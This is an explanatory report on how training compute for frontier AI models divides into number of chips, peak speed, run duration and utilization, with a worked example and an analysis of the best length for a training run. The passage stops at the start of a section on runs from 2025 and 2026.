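# How much more AI training compute can come from longer runs and better chip utilization

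## The factors that multiply into training compute

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does a task such as predicting text well. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

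Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to increases in scale. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

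A developer can get more compute for the next model by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer, or using more of their peak speed. The number of chips can keep growing as long as factories can make them and somebody pays, but the length of a run and the share of peak speed used both have upper limits. How much these two can still add affects how long training compute can keep growing at its recent pace and what that growth will cost.

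### The identity and its terms

The amount of computing in a run follows from multiplication, much as distance is speed times time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives it as training time × number of processor cores × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate. The European Commission (2025) adopted the same formula, with the letters C = N · L · H · U, in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether their models fall under the compute thresholds of the EU's AI Act. Here U is a single number for utilization. Splitting it in two separates two quite different kinds of loss:

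**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × duration × MFU × goodput**

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many multiplications at once. Thousands of them work on one model at the same time, each on its own part of the data or the model.

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum FLOP/s in a given number format. The format matters because halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak. For a run that does its arithmetic in 16 bits, dividing by the chip's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak would then halve the calculated utilization without changing the training compute.

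Duration is calendar time from the start of the run to its end, including any hours in which the chips do nothing useful.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the FLOP/s used for the model's own arithmetic while training is running, divided by the chips' combined peak FLOP/s. It excludes repeated work, which occurs because training software sometimes discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. The European Commission likewise lets developers leave such recomputation out of their totals. MFU stays well below 100 percent largely because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

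Goodput is the share of the run's calendar time spent on training steps that are kept in the final model. A step is one update to the model's parameters. When hardware fails, the run stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. The run loses the time the restart takes and any progress made since that copy was saved.

Overall utilization is MFU times goodput, and it is the correct value for U when L is calendar time. It is not always clear whether a published figure is MFU or overall utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilization for large distributed runs, without separating out the time lost to failures.

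### A worked case: Beam

Few developers publish all five factors. The AI company Reflection did so for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days of pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. It puts each chip's peak speed at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format. MFU was 21 percent when training ran steadily but averaged 18 percent because training warmed up slowly after each restart. Goodput over the whole run was 77 percent.

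| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6,144 | – |
| Peak speed | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Duration | 21.9 days (1.89 million seconds) | 2.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MFU | 18% | 4.71 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Goodput | 77% | 3.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At full theoretical speed, the cluster would have performed more operations in three weeks than GPT-4's entire training took. About 14 percent of that theoretical total went into Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites in its introduction the steady 21 percent MFU and a goodput of 92.3 percent, which Reflection reached only in the last 3.4 days, after a batch of fixes. Applying those two figures to the whole run would give 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40 percent more than the run's averages give.

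There is an independent way to check the total, which is to count the operations the model needs. Text enters a model in pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much. It needs two calculations of that size for each layer of the network: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text: 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. So:

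6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 8 percent higher. Rounding explains only some of the difference, because the average MFU would have to be 16.6 percent, not 18, for the two figures to agree. Reflection also leaves the core of the attention mechanism, in which tokens exchange information, out of its MFU. This is about 2 percent of the total arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the difference because the 6-FLOP rule leaves it out too.

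More likely, the averages are not quite compatible. Reflection averages MFU over the steps the chips executed. If that average weights every step equally, the slow steps after a restart count for too little, because they take longer than the fast ones. Another possible cause is the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Reflection defines goodput as a share of the total duration, which suggests 21.9 days, but if the 77 percent refers to the remaining 20.2 days, the product drops to 3.34 × 10²⁴ and the gap disappears. Either way, the discrepancy is small compared with the 30 percent error the European Commission accepts in such estimates.

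Both figures are for pretraining alone. In a later reinforcement learning stage, Beam attempted tasks and Reflection's software adjusted it according to its scores. This stage used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, roughly twice the chip-time of pretraining, although around four-fifths of those GPUs were running the model to produce attempts, not updating it. The identity applies to each stage separately, using that stage's chips, duration and utilization, and total training compute is the sum across stages.

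### How growth divides among the factors

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. If a developer doubles the number of chips and trains for half as long again, compute triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). Adding the percentages would give the wrong answer: 100 percent more chips and 50 percent more time make 200 percent more compute, not 150. Logarithms fix this, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

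log(growth of compute) = log(growth of chips) + log(growth of peak speed) + log(growth of duration) + log(growth of MFU) + log(growth of goodput)

Each factor's share of the growth is then its own logarithm divided by the sum.

Epoch AI made this calculation for frontier models since 2018, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to each factor separately, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

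| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Training compute, from a direct fit | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | – |

Longer runs have thus contributed more than faster chips, which may surprise anyone used to thinking of progress in computing as progress in hardware.

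The three medians multiply to 3.65x a year, below the direct estimate of 4.17x. The gap comes from missing data, not from rising utilization, which the table omits. Developers disclose different things about different models, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it had all three factors, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

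The evidence on utilization is thin, with estimates for only 22 of the models. Among these, utilization grew about 1.1x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.0x (no growth) to 1.2x. At face value, this trend would account for 7 percent of compute growth, but Epoch AI left it out of the decomposition because both the sample and the trend were so small.

The shares in the table also depend on the choice of sample. Using the five largest models instead of ten raises the share due to more chips from 40 to 48 percent. If the sample starts in 2017, peak speed grows 1.6x a year. Many of the underlying numbers are estimates. Epoch AI allows an error of up to a factor of three either way for entries in the best of its three confidence grades, and a factor of about 31 for the most speculative, which include GPT-4. Errors of that size matter less for a trend over many models than for any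 single model, but they are still a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

Estimates of total growth other than 4.2x a year are also defensible. Epoch AI reached that figure in 2024 by leaving out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulated games. With them included, growth after 2018 is 3.3x a year. The fivefold rate is for language models since 2020, a narrower group over a shorter period. The decomposition applies to the 4.2x figure, and the fivefold growth may not divide in the same proportions.

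### Headroom

A factor's headroom is its ceiling divided by its present value, which is the most it can still multiply compute by. Beam's goodput was 77 percent and cannot pass 100 percent, so its headroom was 1.3. Beam's MFU was 18 percent, which left headroom of 5.6 against the same limit. Headrooms multiply just as the factors do, so perfect use of the chips would have given Beam 7.2 times the compute. This is a theoretical upper bound, since the practical ceiling on MFU is much lower than 100 percent.

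A ceiling on run length limits how far longer runs can raise training compute, and compute grows more slowly once runs reach it. Suppose a developer now trains for three months, gains nothing by going beyond nine, and lengthens its runs by half every year, while more and faster chips together double its compute every year. Longer runs can multiply its compute by at most three. Its compute triples every year until runs reach nine months, a little under three years from now, and then doubles every year.

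| Year | Duration (months) | Multiple from chips | Multiple from duration | Training compute | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3x |
| 2 | 6.75 | 4 | 2.25 | 9 | 3x |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 2.7x |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 3 | 48 | 2x |
| 5 | 9 | 32 | 3 | 96 | 2x |

From year 4 on, compute grows as fast as it would have if the runs had never become longer. The developer still has three times as much compute as it would have had, but it would have reached the same level about 1.6 years later with more and faster chips alone.

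Headroom of *h* spread over *T* years can multiply yearly growth by at most *h*^(1/*T*). For headroom of 3, this is 1.44x a year over three years, 1.25x over five and 1.12x over ten. Even headroom of 10 allows only 1.26x a year over ten years. Duration has recently grown unusually fast, at 1.53x a year. If that continued for another decade, duration would increase 70-fold, turning a three-month run into one of more than 17 years.

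### The argument in numbered form

Epoch AI has published the core of the case as it applies to duration. Longer runs have supplied about a third of compute growth since 2018, and runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, so growth could slow once runs stop lengthening unless developers add chips faster. The same reasoning extends to utilization:

1. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, duration, MFU and goodput, so its growth rate is the product of theirs.
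2. Duration has a ceiling, because a long enough run loses out to one that starts later with better chips and methods.
3. MFU and goodput cannot exceed 100 percent, and in practice MFU has a ceiling far below that.
4. Present values are close enough to these ceilings that the remaining headroom is worth only a few years of growth at the recent rate.
5. A factor with a ceiling can raise the level of compute but cannot sustain its growth.
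6. Peak speed per chip rises too slowly to sustain the recent growth of training compute without help.
7. Therefore further growth at anything like the recent rate must rest almost entirely on more chips, and on the money to buy and run them.

The identity and how a ceiling on one factor affects growth follow from arithmetic, but it takes data to find where the ceilings on duration and MFU lie and how close developers have come to them. A ceiling on the duration of one run might matter less if developers can carry training over from one model to the next.

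"Almost entirely" is the weakest part of the conclusion, because chips that get 1.41x faster each year would still supply about a quarter of 4.17x annual growth on a logarithmic scale. The conclusion is safer as a claim about hardware spending in general, which buys faster chips as well as more of them. It also applies only to training compute. Effective compute, which weights each operation by the quality of the training methods, can keep rising through better algorithms even if the number of operations stays the same.

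## Why starting later can beat training longer

The arithmetic of training compute sets no limit on how long a developer can train the same model on the same chips. In *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that a ten-year run would be a mistake, because a rival could start much later, with better chips and better methods, and have a better model by the same date. They treat the start date as an optimization problem, and the solution gives a ceiling on the length of a run. The case for a limit depends on this ceiling.

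### Waiting for better chips

In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline, T. It picks a start date, S, spends all the money on chips that day and trains until the deadline, so the run lasts L = T − S. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If H(S) is the price-performance of chips on the start date, in FLOP/s per dollar, then the compute each dollar yields by the deadline is:

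**F = H(S) × (T − S)**

Suppose price-performance grows exponentially at rate *g*, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. (Growth of 1.35x a year means *g* = 0.30.) The effect of a slightly later start on F is then:

**dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]**

This is zero when T − S = 1/*g*, so the best run has length 1/*g*. That length depends only on how fast chips improve, not on the budget, the deadline or the quality of today's chips. Delaying the start by one day makes the chips better by a fraction *g*/365 but shortens the run by a day. The delay increases total compute only if the run is longer than 1/*g*, because one day is then a smaller fraction of the run than *g*/365.

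Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* 0.281 and the best run length 3.55 years. The table applies this to a developer in 2022 with a deadline in 2030.

| Start | Years of training | Price-performance (2022 = 1) | Compute by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1.75 | 10.5 |
| 2026 | 4 | 3.08 | 12.3 |
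| Mid-2026 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 12.4 |
| 2028 | 2 | 5.40 | 10.8 |
| 2029 | 1 | 7.15 | 7.1 |

The developer ends up with about 55 percent more compute if it waits four and a half years than if it starts at once.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

A limit of three and a half years would hardly matter to anyone, since frontier runs last months. Two additions bring it down.

The first is algorithmic progress. If a developer fixes its training methods when the run begins, a later start also means better methods. The developer now maximizes effective compute, A(S) × H(S) × (T − S), where A(S) is the quality of the methods available on the start date. Exponential growth rates add, so if methods improve at rate *a* and price-performance at rate *p*, the best length is 1/(*p* + *a*). Sevilla and colleagues based *a* on a computer vision finding that the compute needed for a given result had fallen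 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year. This gives *a* = 0.541 and a best length of 1.22 years, which is the source of the "14-15 months" in the article's headline.

The second reason is that budgets grow. The compute of large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, much faster than price-performance alone could explain. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the rest to spending, which implies that spending grew 2.8x a year (a rate, *b*, of 1.03). A developer that can spend only once, on the day the run starts, has a strong reason to wait for more money. The best run length is 9.1 months when accounting for better chips and bigger budgets, and 6.5 months when also accounting for better methods.

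Readers may still see a figure of about 2.5 months for that last case, because the original article used too high a growth rate for budgets. Epoch AI corrected the calculation in 2023, but the summary at the top of the article still has "less than 3 months".

### Adding chips during the run

Budgets matter this much only because the developer has to buy everything at the start. In practice it can save the state of the model, connect more chips and carry on. Let B(t) be the money available by time t. The run's compute is now the output of the chips bought at the start plus the output of every chip bought later, each working from its purchase to the deadline:

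**F = H(S)·B(S)·(T − S) + ∫ H(u)·B′(u)·(T − u) du, for u from S to T**

A slightly later start changes the first term in proportion to (*p* + *b*)L − 1. It also removes a slice proportional to *b*L from the beginning of the integral. The two *b*L terms cancel, so the best length satisfies *p*L = 1. That makes it 1/*p*, or 3.6 years, the same as with a fixed budget. The developer no longer gains by waiting for money, because the money arrives during the run anyway.

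In May 2026 Epoch AI added the case that combines this with algorithmic progress, which Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out. The whole of F is multiplied by A(S), because the chips that join late still run the methods chosen at the start. The best length then satisfies:

**(1 + a/(b + p))·p·L + (a·b/(b + p)²)·(e^((b + p)L) − 1) = 1**

This equation can't be rearranged into a formula for L, but solving it numerically with the 2022 growth rates gives L = 10.2 months. It reduces to the earlier results *p*L = 1 when there is no algorithmic progress and (*p* + *a*)L = 1 when the budget is constant.

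Rising budgets still shorten the best run from 14.6 months to 10.2, even when chips can be added partway through. When spending nearly triples every year, much of a run's compute comes from chips that arrive late, and the first months contribute relatively little. But the start date fixes the methods for the whole run, so starting later sacrifices little compute and improves the methods used throughout.

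The equation also assumes that new chips can be added to a run without losing efficiency. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that a new generation usually has more memory and new number formats, so a model laid out for the old chips would use the new ones less efficiently. With that loss, the best run length should be between 6.5 months, the result with no added chips, and 10.2 months, the result when added chips lose no efficiency.

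### The limit with newer inputs

In 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation with newer trends for language models, using algorithmic progress of 3x a year (with an interval from 2x to 6x) and price-performance growth of 1.35x a year (1.25x to 1.47x). The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40. Dividing 12 months by 1.40 gives 8.6 months, which is where the nine-month limit comes from. Carrying the uncertainty in both inputs through the formula gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

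Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the update, reasoning that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run in progress. That would be a good reason if methods weren't improving, but the equation added in 2026 shows that it is not quite enough when they are. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5x a year. Using that rate in the equation with the 2025 inputs gives 6.4 months instead of 8.6. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs rather than more chips, but even with budgets growing 2.5x a year, the result is only 6.8 months.

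The next table compares the current results of Sevilla and colleagues with the same cases recalculated so that each year methods improve 3x, price-performance improves 1.35x and budgets grow 3.5x. In the right-hand column, only the 8.6-month figure is a published estimate.

| What improves with time | 2022 inputs | Newer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and budgets, with chips added mid-run | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
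| Chips and methods | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets, with chips added mid-run | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Chips and budgets, no chips added | 9.1 months | 7.7 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets, no chips added | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |

The choice of price-performance estimate makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, finds growth of 1.49x a year since 2023 (interval 1.36x to 1.66x). Using that rate lowers the 8.6 months to 8.0, and the two ends of the interval give 8.5 and 7.5. Algorithmic progress matters far more, as the calculations below from the chips-and-methods formula show.

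| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length if price-performance grows 1.35x | If it grows 1.49x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 30 months |
| 1.5x | 17.0 months | 14.9 months |
| 2x | 12.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 3x | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 6x | 5.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 10x | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 50x | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |

It is also the harder of the two to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, ranging from about 2.8x to 4x a year. The formula gives a best run length of 9.0 months for the lowest estimate and 7.1 months for the highest.

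Other estimation methods give faster rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on one scale of capability. They looked at families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, which shows how much capability extra compute adds when training methods stay the same. They attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to better training methods. Their central estimate is 6x a year, but it rests on just three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone implies 4x and another 20x, which would put the best training run length at 7.1 or 3.6 months. Their estimates range from 1x to 50x.

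Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Taken at face value, that makes the best run length 4.6 months, with a range from 2.8 to 12.1. But Ho's figure includes progress in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. That progress gives a developer less reason to delay pretraining, because the developer can choose its post-training methods when pretraining ends.

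*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a developer gains the full measured rate by waiting. It found that some improvements are worth more the more compute a run uses. Its experiments compared a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods would then come from developers building bigger models, and a developer that waits a year but trains with the same compute wouldn't get that part.

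At a scale of 10²³ FLOP, the results imply 2.23x a year and a best training length of 10.9 months. This evidence is suggestive at most, since no experiment used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before the essay while training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale and easier to explain by better data.

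A rate of 3x a year is thus a reasonable central value, but an uncertain one. The best run gets longer if research slows down and shorter if it speeds up. AI itself could speed it up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists one early sign from OpenAI, where contributors to the coding tool Codex merged code of a kind that takes very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. However, this figure covers a single project, and more code does not necessarily mean better training methods.

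Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) considers what would happen to training runs if AI took over AI research completely. For the overall pace of progress to double, developers would have to find improvements twice as fast and train each new model in half the time. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If an improvement halves the compute a model needs, the developer can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Under Forethought's middle assumptions, efficiency must double about five times before research doubles in speed, and halving the training time takes one more doubling.

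In Forethought's simulations, the efficiency of training methods doubles every month, which Forethought estimates is about ten times the present pace. At that rate, the chips-and-methods formula gives a best run length of about six weeks. Changes in run length would then not raise the ordinary count of FLOP per run, which might well fall even while effective compute was growing faster than ever.

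### What a run of the wrong length loses

So far the limit has been a single number, but a run that passes it doesn't suddenly become worthless. For a fixed deadline, effective compute varies with the length of the run as:

**L × e^(−gL)**

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. The curve rises steeply at first, flattens around 1/*g* and then falls slowly. The 2025 inputs, where *g* is 1.40, give the following results.

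| Length of run | Effective compute as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 3.5 months | 74% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 17.2 months | 74% |
| 24 months | 46% |

These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of real runs. A run twice the best length gets only about 26 percent less effective compute than a run of the best length, and the developer could make up the difference with 36 percent more chips. Any length from 5.2 to 13.1 months gives effective compute within 10 percent of the maximum.

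A developer also loses little by getting the inputs somewhat wrong. If it trains for 8.6 months, it loses 6 percent if the true optimum is 6.1 months and 10 percent if it is 14.2 months, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval.

The same flatness means that the last months below the ceiling add very little. Stretching a run from 3.5 months to 8.6 gives 2.45 times as much training time. But to finish on the same date, the developer has to start five months earlier, with chips that provide about 12 percent less compute per dollar, so actual FLOP increases only 2.2x. The training methods are also five months older. With methods improving 3x a year, this reduces effective compute by another 37 percent, leaving a gain of 36 percent.

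Most of the gain from longer training comes early. Extending a run from 3.5 to 4.5 months adds 14 percent, while extending it from 7.6 to 8.6 months adds less than 1 percent. A developer that could use its chips for something else, such as serving customers or testing ideas for the next model, would have good reason to stop well before the theoretical optimum. Developers lose little by training past that optimum, but they also have little to gain by reaching it.

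### Without a fixed deadline

Real developers can move their deadlines, and most would rather have a good model a month late than a worse one on time. Starting later can still beat training longer in that case. In a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when to start a calculation of fixed size to finish it as early as possible, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.

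If the job would take *N* months on today's machines and the researcher waits *s* months before buying one, the job finishes after *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months. This total is shortest when the researcher waits until the calculation itself would take 18/ln 2, or 26 months, which is again 1/*g*. A job that would take 41.2 months today finishes soonest if the researcher waits a year. The calculation then takes 26 months, and the job finishes more than three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

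The same holds for a training run with the 2025 inputs. If a developer wants a model that would take 18 months to train with today's chips and methods, it should wait 6.4 months and then train for 8.6. It will have the model after 15 months instead of 18.

Sevilla and colleagues defend the deadline with a different argument, based on competition. Many developers start runs at different times, and among the models released in any one quarter, the one trained for closest to the best length should have the most compute. Developers would then end up near the optimum without calculating it, because the others fall behind. But this argument needs competitors with similar budgets, and the flat curve weakens it further. A developer with twice its rivals' chips would still be ahead of them after training for twice the best length. A three-year run would put a developer far behind its competitors,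 but a one-year run would hardly set it back. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* disputes that developers in fact behave as the model implies.

### Progress in jumps

In the formula, chips improve a little every day, but new generations actually arrive every year or two. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of the chips bought each quarter rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A developer that assumed each rate was permanent would have calculated a best run length of 10.4 months in the first period and 6.7 months in the second.

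Because chips improve in jumps, it is more useful to ask whether to wait for the next generation. Leaving aside better methods, chips that double performance per dollar are worth waiting for if they arrive in the first half of the time remaining before the deadline. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of its older H100 at the end of 2025, and a jump of that size is worth waiting for if the wait takes less than 57 percent of the remaining time. A developer that has just missed a new generation should therefore wait less than the smooth formula suggests, and one that expects new chips next month should wait for them. Sevilla and colleagues expected such adjustments to change the best length by a few months but not to change the main conclusion. This seems right for chips, which contribute only about a fifth of *g* under the 2025 inputs.

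Progress is also hard to predict. Sevilla and colleagues draw on portfolio theory, which says that an investor unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. They infer that uncertainty makes the best training run shorter, so they treat their own figures as overestimates, but they didn't try to calculate by how much.

### Rented chips and resale value

The weakest assumption seems to be that developers buy their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A renter pays for each hour of each chip, so a thousand chips for a hundred days cost as much as a hundred thousand chips for one day. If chips and methods improve all the time, the renter should wait until just before the deadline and then train on an enormous number of chips, so the best length for a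 training run drops towards zero.

Buying leads to the same result if the buyer can resell the chips at a fair price, since its cost is then only their loss in value. Subtracting resale value from the purchase price in the formula confirms this. If chips lose value at a steady rate, the shortest possible run is best unless that rate is more than twice *g*. With *g* at 1.40, that would mean a chip losing 94 percent of its value in a year. The original model doesn't produce this result because it treats chips as worthless once the run ends, which they plainly aren't. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

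Yet nobody trains a frontier model in a day, because a run can only make good use of so many chips at once and because nobody can rent enough chips to do so at short notice. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found in early 2026 that even 64 H100s were hard to get and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. AI developers instead sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters that may hold tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term contracts.

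A developer with such contracts has a certain amount of computing power at any moment, and it pays for that power whether or not a big run is under way. It no longer chooses when to buy, but it still has to choose when to fix its methods. Suppose it gives a constant share of its capacity to each run, and its capacity grows at rate *c* while methods improve at rate *a*. Maximizing effective compute at the deadline now gives:

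**L = ln(1 + c/a)/c**

If capacity stays constant, this ceiling is 1/*a*, or 10.9 months for algorithmic progress of 3x a year. If capacity grows 4.5x a year, as Epoch AI's central estimates imply for OpenAI in 2025, it is 6.9 months. So the ceiling is about the same for developers with long contracts, although chip prices are no longer the reason for it.

Rental prices in 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that computing always gets cheaper for those who wait. SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer that put off renting over those five months would have got 28 percent less computing for its money. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked the prices that cloud companies post for chips available on demand. The median price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October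 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 and the median for older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and providers changed over that time, so these figures don't measure the price of a constant product.

If price-performance doesn't improve, the best run length depends only on how fast methods improve. At 3x a year, it is 10.9 months, only about two months longer than the 8.6 months. But if rents kept rising as fast as H100 rents did between October 2025 and March 2026, the same formula would give about three years, because higher rents would cancel most of the benefit of waiting for better methods. That would require rents to more than double every year throughout the run.

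The model also leaves out the cost of electricity, as one commenter on *The longest training run* objected, but including it would make little difference. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about $1,100 a year at the commenter's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even doubled to allow generously for cooling, that is small compared with the chip's price of about $26,000 in 2025.

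### Methods frozen at the start

The most important assumption is that a run keeps the methods it started with, because algorithmic progress supplies most of *g*. If a developer could adopt every improvement as soon as it appeared, without penalty, algorithmic progress would give it no reason to wait. The best length would then depend only on chips, and would be 40 months with price-performance growing 1.35x a year. If the run could take in half of the progress made during it, measured on a logarithmic scale, the best length would be 14.1 months. The ceiling therefore depends more on how much a developer can change partway through a run, or carry over from one model to the next, than on any plausible error in the long-run trend of price-performance.

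## How long developers train in practice

As far as outsiders can tell, no developer has yet trained a frontier language model for nine months. The evidence on whether training runs are still getting longer, and on what stops them from doing so where they aren't, is more limited than the theory.

### The measured trend

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) used Epoch AI's database to measure how quickly training runs have lengthened. Their sample was the 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release and had an estimated training duration. They fitted a line to log duration against publication date and found that runs had lengthened about 1.4x a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x). This is slower than the 1.53x a year in Epoch AI's decomposition of compute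 growth, which starts in 2018 and uses the ten largest models of any kind.

Emberson and Edelman estimated when runs would reach the limit by repeatedly drawing one trend from resampled data and one limit from the uncertain inputs behind the 8.6-month figure, then recording the date the two met. The median date was May 2027, with a 5th percentile of August 2025 and a 95th of September 2029. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty in the limit, whose interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run length growing 1.4x a year takes two and a half years to cover that range.

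The date when training runs reach their maximum length also depends on the limit chosen. Epoch AI's draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* caps runs at one year and has a central estimate of March 2029. This is later than the estimate for an 8.6-month cap, but the longer cap explains only about a year of the difference, so the rest must come from a different fit to the data.

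The projection has training runs lengthening by a factor of 1.4 each year and reaching 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies roughly 3.9 months at the start of 2025 and 7.5 months in December 2026. If the trend has held, a typical frontier model published now should have trained for more than seven months.

### What undisclosed durations do to the trend

The interval of 1.3x to 1.5x reflects the scatter among the 38 models but not the effect of missing models, because resampling can only draw from runs with an estimated length.

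Secrecy removes models from the fit when their training duration is unknown, and it lets smaller models into the five largest when a larger model's compute can't be estimated. Both problems are worst for recent models, which matter most for a projection. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With compute growing fivefold a year, a model released a year later would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on trend. Developers may have trained nothing much larger since, but more likely they haven't published enough for anyone to make an estimate.

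The direction of the bias is unclear. The fitted trend could be too steep if the companies with the biggest clusters are the most secretive, since they need less time to reach a given amount of compute. It could also be too shallow if those companies are hiding unusually long runs. The size of the possible error is easier to estimate. The trend implies that runs lasted about 22 days in early 2020. If frontier runs in late 2026 last three and a half months, run length has grown about 1.25x a year since early 2020, and at that rate runs would not reach 8.6 months until around the end of 2030.

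### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Few developers have disclosed how long their recent runs took. The runs whose length is public, or can be worked out, are all short.

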